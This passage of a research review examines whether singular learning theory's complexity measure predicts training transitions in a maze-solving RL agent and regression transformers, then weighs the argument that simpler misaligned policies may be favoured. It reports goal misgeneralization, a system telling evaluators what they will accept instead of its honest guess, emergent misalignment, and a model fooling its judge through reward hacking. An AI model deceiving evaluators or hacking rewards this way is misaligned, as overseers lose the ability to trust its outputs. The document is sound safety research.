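A stronger test is whether the transitions happen when the formula for n* predicts. This test requires converting updates into trajectories. The natural rule, which Elliott and colleagues discuss, is to count every trajectory that has influenced the parameters so far, so n is the number of updates times the number of rollouts per update.

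They fitted the time of the first transition, from the up-or-left policy to the en-route policy, to α and the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ). In the January version the fit was

updates = 175.5 + 459.2α + 12.0h

with an R² of 0.87 and errors of up to 30%. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 this gives 1,051 updates. The revised fit gives about 990, or 9.5 million rollouts.

The prediction uses δλ = 126.2 − 28.4 = 97.8. With β = 1 and an illustrative regret gap of 0.1, the ratio δλ/(βδG) is 978, which gives an n* of about 8,900. The exact policies have a gap of 0.139, which lowers n* to about 6,100. With either gap, the posterior should have switched before the end of the first update, which uses 9,600 rollouts, and training used about a thousand times that many.

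Errors in the inputs would have to be very large to explain this discrepancy. At 9.5 million trajectories, the en-route policy's advantage in total regret is about 1.3 million, while its extra complexity penalty is about 1,600. For the two to balance, δλ would have to be about 82,000 instead of 98. That approaches half the number of weights in the network, which is the value of λ for a regular model, and is far above any of the sampler's estimates. The terms that the leading-order formula omits came to 22.8 in the ten-context problem, and they would have to exceed a million here to make up the difference.

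The remaining possibility is that a trajectory used in one small gradient step counts for much less than one in the posterior. A β of about 0.001 would make the two numbers match. The theory doesn't supply that value, so it would have to be fitted to the observed transition, and the formula would then no longer predict when the transition happens.

The estimates suggest that a fitted β would not be useful for predicting the next transition, because it would give the wrong time.

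| Switch | Regret saved | λ added | λ added per unit of regret | n* at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left to en-route | 0.139 | 97.8 | 702 | 6,100 |
| En-route to cheese | 0.373 | 202.5 | 542 | 4,600 |
| Up-or-left to cheese | 0.513 | 300.3 | 586 | 5,000 |

By the time the en-route policy overtakes the up-or-left policy, the cheese policy is already ahead of both. The most probable policy under the posterior would therefore change directly from up-or-left to cheese at about 5,000 trajectories, and would never be the en-route policy. Changing β moves all three switches together without changing their order. Yet 23 of the 25 training runs visited the en-route policy.

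This result is sensitive to the estimates. The en-route policy would be the most probable for a period if its λ were below 110 instead of 126, and also if the January averages were used. A test in the revised paper supports the order in the table, though its purpose was to show that λ̂ is not simply a linear function of regret. Over the 23 runs with all three policies, λ̂ rose significantly more per unit of return gained in the first transition than in the second.

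The effect of α also fits poorly with the posterior explanation. Raising α from 0.47 to 0.68 increases the regret gap between the first two policies from 0.124 to 0.149. If δλ stays the same, n* should fall by about a fifth. In the January fit, the transition instead comes about 100 updates later, and in the revised fit it also comes later as α rises. Elliott and colleagues themselves say that a larger α gives the agent more incentive to leave the up-or-left policy.

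### Plateaus without a posterior

Gradient training can produce the same staircase without any preference for simplicity. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work on several kinds of model, including deep linear networks, that move from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss during training. In many of these models, the plateaus occur near saddle points, where the slope is almost zero but some direction still leads down.

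A model with four weights is enough to show how this works. Let the loss be

½(1 − ab)² + ½(0.25 − cd)²

and start all four weights at 0.01. The slope for a is proportional to b and the slope for b is proportional to a, so while both are small they grow slowly. Following the exact slope, the product ab reaches half its target at time 4.6. The product cd has a weaker pull and reaches half its target at time 15.6. In between, the loss stays close to 0.03, and an observer would see a plateau.

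This calculation uses the true loss, so it does not depend on the amount of data, yet complexity still increases at each step. Once ab has reached its target, changing the product raises the loss, which adds 1/2 to λ. The same happens later for cd. Under either explanation, λ̂ should therefore rise during training.

The first two policies in the cheese grid look more like saddle points than local minima. In the top row, a move up is wasted, so the up-or-left policy would do better by moving left more often there. But the network must first learn to detect the top row, which is slow if its early layers do not yet carry useful information about position. The en-route policy, like the corner policy, could probably improve by shifting a little probability towards a cheese that its usual route misses. The free energy formula may therefore not apply to either policy.

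Differences between runs support the same conclusion. All 104 networks at α = 0.5 had the same task and architecture, so the formula assigns them the same preferences. Whether a network skipped the en-route policy must have depended on its initial weights or on chance during training.

### Removing twenty starting positions

An experiment in the companion paper, though run for another purpose, separates the two explanations more clearly. The *susceptibility* of part of a network to a starting position measures how much that part's λ would change if the position became slightly more common in training. Elliott and colleagues estimate it for six parts of the cheese network, using the same kind of sampling as for λ.

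During the up-or-left phase, the last two layers account for most of λ, as we would expect, since a policy that ignores the grid doesn't need the convolutional layers that process it. The convolutional layers account for most of λ once the en-route policy appears. But even in the first phase, when the policy is the same everywhere, the susceptibilities differ between starting positions from which the mouse can reach the cheese and most of those from which it can't.

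The exceptions are two small groups of positions. In one, the cheese is immediately to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse starts further down the left-hand column. In the other, the cheese is immediately below the corner and the mouse starts further along the top row. The up-or-left policy never reaches the cheese from these positions, yet their susceptibilities were about four times those of comparable positions.

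Elliott and colleagues removed both groups from training at α = 0.6. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions near the bottom-right corner from other runs.

| Training positions | Runs | Cheese policy by update 5,000 | Cheese policy by end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 35% | 91% |
| Without the control group | 100 | 37% | 89% |
| Without the two groups | 100 | 18% | 67% |

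The effect is large for such a small change. The two groups contain about 20 of the 14,520 starting positions and account for fewer than one in a thousand training episodes. Removing them changes the regret gap between the en-route and cheese policies by less than a tenth of a percent and can hardly affect the cheese policy's complexity. The formula for n* therefore predicts almost no delay.

A simple explanation is that, without episodes starting from these positions, the better policy is just as good but harder for gradient training to find. In these episodes, the en-route policy takes the mouse to the corner, where it keeps bumping into the wall with the cheese in the next cell. If the mouse has a 1% chance of stepping toward the cheese on each attempt, it finds the cheese within 50 attempts about 40% of the time. This makes these episodes among the easiest places to discover that moving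 right or down can earn reward.

The paper's explanation is that unrewarded starts influence the parameters early on mainly through these positions, which is compatible with the simpler account. The local geometry of the regret showed which positions would matter before the policy used them, so researchers can learn something about training from susceptibilities even where comparisons of posterior weight fail.

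### Simplification after the policy settles

After a network has learned the cheese policy, λ̂ continues to fall gradually. This fall is harder to attribute to a search for reward, because little reward is left to gain. In ten runs at α = 0.6, Elliott and colleagues found an average rank correlation of −0.99 between λ̂ and training time during this phase. The total curvature of the regret also fell, but less consistently, with a correlation of −0.49.

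They interpret this as a simplification inside the network. When the cheese policy first appears, the susceptibilities form two clusters. One contains the starting positions below or to the right of the cheese, where the en-route policy already worked, and the other contains the rest. This suggests the network keeps its old method for the first group and adds a new one for the second. The clusters then gradually merge.

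Part of the fall in λ̂ could come from the overall size of the weights, which grows throughout training. Larger weights may widen the gap between the network's scores for right and wrong moves. The same random disturbance would then change fewer decisions, and λ̂ would fall even if the network's method stayed the same. But the distance between the clusters also shrinks relative to their width, with a correlation of −0.52 with training time, so wider score gaps probably don't explain the whole fall.

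The evidence that the old method survives from the en-route phase is mixed. Networks trained at α = 1 never go through that phase, yet 79% of them also handle one or two of the four directions differently from the rest. Which directions differ depends mainly on the initial weights. At α = 0.5, networks that had gone through the en-route policy ended training with a more distinct cluster than those that had not. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared networks 6,000 updates after each had reached the cheese policy.

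A more direct test interfered with each network's internal signals and measured how easily it turned away from the cheese. If the old method survives in networks that visited the en-route policy, this measure should differ more in those networks between starts to the right of or below the cheese and starts to the left of or above it. Instead, the difference was larger in the networks that skipped that policy, at 0.19 against 0.11.

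### Transformers that find the general method first

The regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues are the closest parallel outside reinforcement learning. Their transformers approached ridge regression before memorizing a medium-length list of training tasks. The timing of this shift provides a further test. Memorizing a longer list reduces the loss by less and adds more complexity, so networks trained on longer lists should move away from ridge regression later.

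They measured when each network did best on rules from outside its list, which is roughly when it was closest to ridge regression.

| Rules in the list | Training step closest to ridge regression |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |

The order matches the prediction, but gradient training would also produce it without any preference for simplicity, because a smaller loss gap usually means a weaker gradient towards memorizing.

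The λ estimates only partly support the posterior explanation. For networks trained on short lists, which memorize, the sampler had not settled by the end of its run, so the comparison between memorizing and ridge regression is least reliable on the memorizing side. Carroll and colleagues propose that some unknown principle, in which loss and λ are both central, governs the order in which networks find solutions. They do not claim that training follows the Bayesian formula.

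The regression and cheese networks both see new data at every update, so the number of updates and the amount of data rise together. Changing the batch size would separate them. If posterior preference sets the timing, doubling the rollouts per update should halve the number of updates before a transition and leave the number of trajectories unchanged. If the slope sets the timing, the number of updates should stay about the same, provided that 9,600 rollouts are already enough to estimate the slope accurately.

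## The argument that simple misaligned policies can be preferred

By one common definition, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what a person wants. Developers mostly pursue this indirectly, by choosing training data or rewards that give the behaviour they want the best score. If training penalizes complexity, that may not be enough, because training could select a simpler policy with a worse score. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues make this argument for supervised learning in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), and Elliott and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning.

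### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The best policy for the training reward is safe, and so is any policy whose regret is below some tolerance. Elliott and colleagues say that theoretical guarantees of alignment, where they exist at all, assume that training gets this close.
2. Another policy has a regret of δG, which is above the tolerance, and a learning coefficient that is lower by δλ.
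3. The number of trajectories n is small enough that δλ exceeds (n / log n) δG, so the Gibbs posterior favors the simpler policy.
4. Training tends to produce the policy that the posterior favors.

If all four premises hold, training can end with a policy outside the tolerance, even though the reward was right and a better policy was available. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call such a policy "a simplification of our intent". With enough data, the third premise fails and developers get the behaviour they specified.

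With a billion trajectories, n / log n is about 48 million. If δλ is a million, the posterior favors the simpler policy as long as its regret is below about 0.02. If a failed episode forfeits a reward of 1, the simpler policy could fail completely in about one episode in fifty and still be favored. The last column of the table uses δλ = 300, which is roughly the difference in estimated λ between the simplest and the best policy in the cheese grid.

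| Trajectories | Largest regret gap, δλ = 1,000,000 | Largest regret gap, δλ = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.00006 |
| 1 billion | 0.021 | 0.000006 |
| 10 billion | 0.0023 | 0.0000007 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00003 | 0.000000008 |

The gap shrinks almost in proportion to the data, so the argument is strong only if δλ is very large. The cheese network has about 197,000 weights. If δλ grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would reach a million in a network with about 660 million weights, which is small by current standards. But nobody has shown that it grows this way. The figures also assume β = 1, so they depend on the scale of the rewards.

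Elliott and colleagues use "misaligned" broadly, for any policy above the tolerance. This includes the mouse that moves up or left at random, which has not learned much yet. A policy that competently pursues something other than the intended goal is a greater worry, but the inequality does not distinguish between the two.

### Equal regret and higher regret

Discussions of simple misaligned policies often run together two situations that need different remedies.

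Sometimes the unintended policy has the same training regret as the intended one, as when the cheese is always in the corner. The posterior then gives more weight to the simpler policy however large n becomes, so more data of the same kind make the problem worse. This also violates the first premise, because an unintended policy has zero regret on the training episodes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about such ties: no training strategy based only on feedback and behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. In their main example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it directly. An honest system reports its best guess, while another system gives the answer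 it predicts the evaluators would accept. As long as the evaluations are correct during training, feedback cannot separate the two.

The theorem shows that the dishonest system is possible, but not how likely it is. A preference for low λ could break the tie, since λ depends on how a network represents its policy as well as on what the policy does, and that preference could favor either system. Predicting the evaluators requires a model of them, which might well be more complex than reporting one's own best guess.

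In the other situation, the unintended policy has higher training regret because a few episodes expose it. More of the same data then helps, but the amount needed depends on how rare those episodes are. In the cheese grid with γ = 0.98, the regret gap between the en-route policy and the cheese policy is 0.622α, where α is the share of episodes with the cheese placed at random. The next table assumes that δλ stays at 202.5, the value estimated for α = 0.6.

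| Episodes with cheese placed at random | Trajectories before the posterior favors the cheese policy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34,000 |
| 1% | 420,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 million |
| 0.001% | 660 million |
| none | never |

For a developer with a fixed budget, very rare episodes are little better than none.

### Goal misgeneralization

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can acquire the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, developers train the model on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In goal misgeneralization, the model generalizes incorrectly from its training data. The argument from simplicity is mainly about goal misgeneralization, since it assumes the reward is correct.

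Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provided the first demonstrations. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, usually missing the coin. However, it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have.

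In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues' mouse kept heading for a corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region around that corner.

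These results show that the failure happens, but not that simplicity causes it. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or give reward more often, but they did not measure the complexity of either policy. In another of their mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Explaining this by saying that color is simpler than shape for this network would require a measure of simplicity that is independent of the agent's choice.

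Elliott and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "arguably" an example of their inequality. Their grid comes closest to supporting this claim, because the estimated λ is higher for the cheese policy than for the policies that favor the corner.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common the revealing levels must be. Their main maze usually has cheese in the corner. In a second maze, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the mouse may learn to seek the dish. In a third, the mouse earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels there mostly have few keys and many chests, so the mouse may learn to collect keys for their own sake.

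In the corner and key mazes, agents given standard training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels exposed it. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. Training on the corner maze lasted 200 million steps, with at most 128 steps per episode, so each agent had at least 1.5 million episodes. In the table above, the posterior switches at 420,000 episodes when α = 1%. The comparison is rough because it borrows λ from a different set-up, but it suggests the posterior would have switched away from the corner before the trained agents did.

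Longer training helped somewhat in the dish maze. When 0.1% of levels separated the cheese from the dish, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough. Both the free energy formula and ordinary slow learning from rare examples would predict this pattern. Under the formula, a signal that is ten times rarer needs slightly more than ten times the data.

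### Training on the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels that expose the policy's mistakes. Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then has a training regret of at most 0.01. If every level in deployment distinguishes the two, and the policy loses at least 0.5 in return on each, its deployment regret is at least 0.5. Their first theorem makes this precise for training that stops within a given distance of the optimum. They state that the theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, since they do not model which near-optimal policy training would select.

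The alternative is to minimize regret on the worst possible mix of levels. An adversary looks for levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return, and the agent trains on those. The paper's second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret has a regret of at most ε on any mix of the same levels. A policy that can see the whole level can be optimal in every one, so the best worst-case regret is zero. The adversary could have chosen any mix that arises in use, so regret on that mix cannot exceed the worst case.

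In the inequality, the adversary increases δG without changing δλ. Raising the share of revealing levels from 1% to 50% makes the regret gap 50 times larger. Developers do not need to know what the proxy is or whether it is simpler.

In the corner maze, every adversarial method tested gave correct generalization at a 1% share. The most capable adversary worked in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used the exact best return for each level, which developers would rarely know. When it instead estimated the best return from the highest one seen so far, it did worse than standard training in the key maze. Agents seldom earned much in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated their regret there. Adversarial training also took about twice as long in the two cheese mazes.

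When no training level distinguished the goals, the method worked only if the adversary could edit levels to create ones that did. So it can fix the problem of equal regret by adding such levels to the training data, if developers can produce them and the reward is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

An adversary that selects only for low returns does not work. In the corner maze, the mouse could not reach the cheese in around 80% of the levels this adversary stored, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. The agent learns nothing from those levels because no policy can get any reward in them. Their regret is therefore zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret discards them.

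### Length bias and resource-seeking

Elliott and colleagues suggest two further examples but give no complexity measurements for either. One concerns reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to score a language model. Researchers have observed reward models that favor longer answers. Elliott and colleagues conjecture that this happens because "longer is better" is simpler to represent than real quality and predicts people's choices almost as well.

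If the explanation is right, more comparisons would correct the bias only if they included cases where the longer answer is worse. Those cases would raise the length rule's loss, and enough of them would eventually outweigh its simplicity. If the longer answer always won, more comparisons would only strengthen the bias. The language model trained afterwards has a misspecification problem, because its reward is already wrong.

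The other suggestion concerns an agent trained in many different environments. The best policy recognizes each environment and adapts to it. A policy of gathering resources might do fairly well in almost all of them and be much simpler. For example, if there were 10,000 environments and each tailored strategy added 100 to λ, δλ would be about a million. With a billion trajectories, the posterior would then favor the resource-gathering policy if it lost less than 0.02 per episode on average.

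Those inputs are invented, and Elliott and colleagues give none of their own. The nearest measured case is the key maze, where agents collected more keys than they could use. It shows that an agent can learn to pursue something that was useful only as a means, but nobody has compared the λ of the two policies. It is also only weak evidence that an agent would seek resources across thousands of unrelated tasks.

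### Whether the intended policy is more complex

The second premise needs a reason to think that the intended policy is the more complex one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine distinctions. They imagine developers specifying the behaviour they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of detail. A rule of thumb that satisfies most of those pages would probably take fewer effective parameters than a policy that satisfies them all. They add that developers who prune or round a network's weights to fit it on a phone deliberately give up accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

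This is plausible for a network that has to learn human values from scratch. But a language model has already learned much about them from text, so representing the intended behaviour may add little complexity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are surprised by how effectively fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also cite evidence that further training easily undoes safety fine-tuning, which suggests that the change is shallow. Neither observation shows which behaviour has the lower λ.

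Simplicity can also favor the solution developers want. In the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues, the simpler solution was the general method, so a designer who wanted the network to handle new tasks would have wanted a stronger complexity penalty.

A related objection is that λ depends on the network's parameterization, so how complex human values seem to people may be a poor guide. Defenders can correctly reply that only the network being trained matters, but then someone has to measure λ in that network.

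An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows how much the representation can matter. The network in the dish maze receives the maze as a stack of grids. At first, they marked the dish on six identical grids and the cheese on one. When they marked the dish on only one grid, standard training was fairly robust even when few levels separated the two objects, so the extra copies had made the network much more likely to learn the wrong goal.

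The leading terms of the free energy do not explain this result. The network's first layer adds up its filtered inputs, so with six identical grids only the sum of the six filters affects the output. The other directions in parameter space do not affect the output and add nothing to λ, so the extra copies leave every policy's regret and λ unchanged. But under gradient training, all six filters receive the same gradient, so their sum moves about six times as fast. The simplest explanation is that the network learned about the dish sooner. The prior could also contribute through the smaller terms of the free energy.

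The result also bears on the fourth premise, that training follows the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that each training step corresponds to the posterior at some value of n, which grows during training. The timing of the transitions in the cheese grid counts against a simple version of this hypothesis. A weaker form of the argument doesn't need the premise, because gradient training can also settle on a proxy that it learns quickly. But then developers can no longer use the inequality to estimate how much regret to expect or how much data would be enough.

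### Tests in language models

The closest tests in language models concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could fit the data by giving bad advice only about money or by becoming generally harmful. The data don't distinguish between these policies, so this resembles the equal-regret case, and a preference for simplicity might favour general harmfulness.

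In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. To look for a better-behaved alternative, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. No run was clearly better aligned than another with similar or higher training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as they evaluated more answers. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem.

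Zhang and colleagues did not estimate λ, but in most of their experiments misalignment increased as the training loss fell. More of the same training should have this effect if the general solution is simpler. But fine-tuning may also overwrite the model's earlier safety training, which they treat as a possible part of the explanation.

The phenomenon is also hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely due to answer length. With lengths matched, the models could again move back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalization as contested, and cites evidence that scores change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers.

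Work on reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, suggests the opposite. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak in the reward. In one run, a small model learned to solve school mathematics problems while another model judged its answers. The gradient grew just as the small model's true score collapsed and it began to fool the judge. Penalizing large gradients, which steers training towards flatter regions, prevented this.

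If flatter regions are also simpler, this suggests that hacked policies are more complex and that a complexity penalty would protect against them. The evidence is indirect, because gradient size and λ are different quantities. Ackermann and colleagues also say that their theory does not rule out regions that are flat but wrong. A reward model that gives slightly more reward for each extra sentence could produce such a region, because its error changes gradually.
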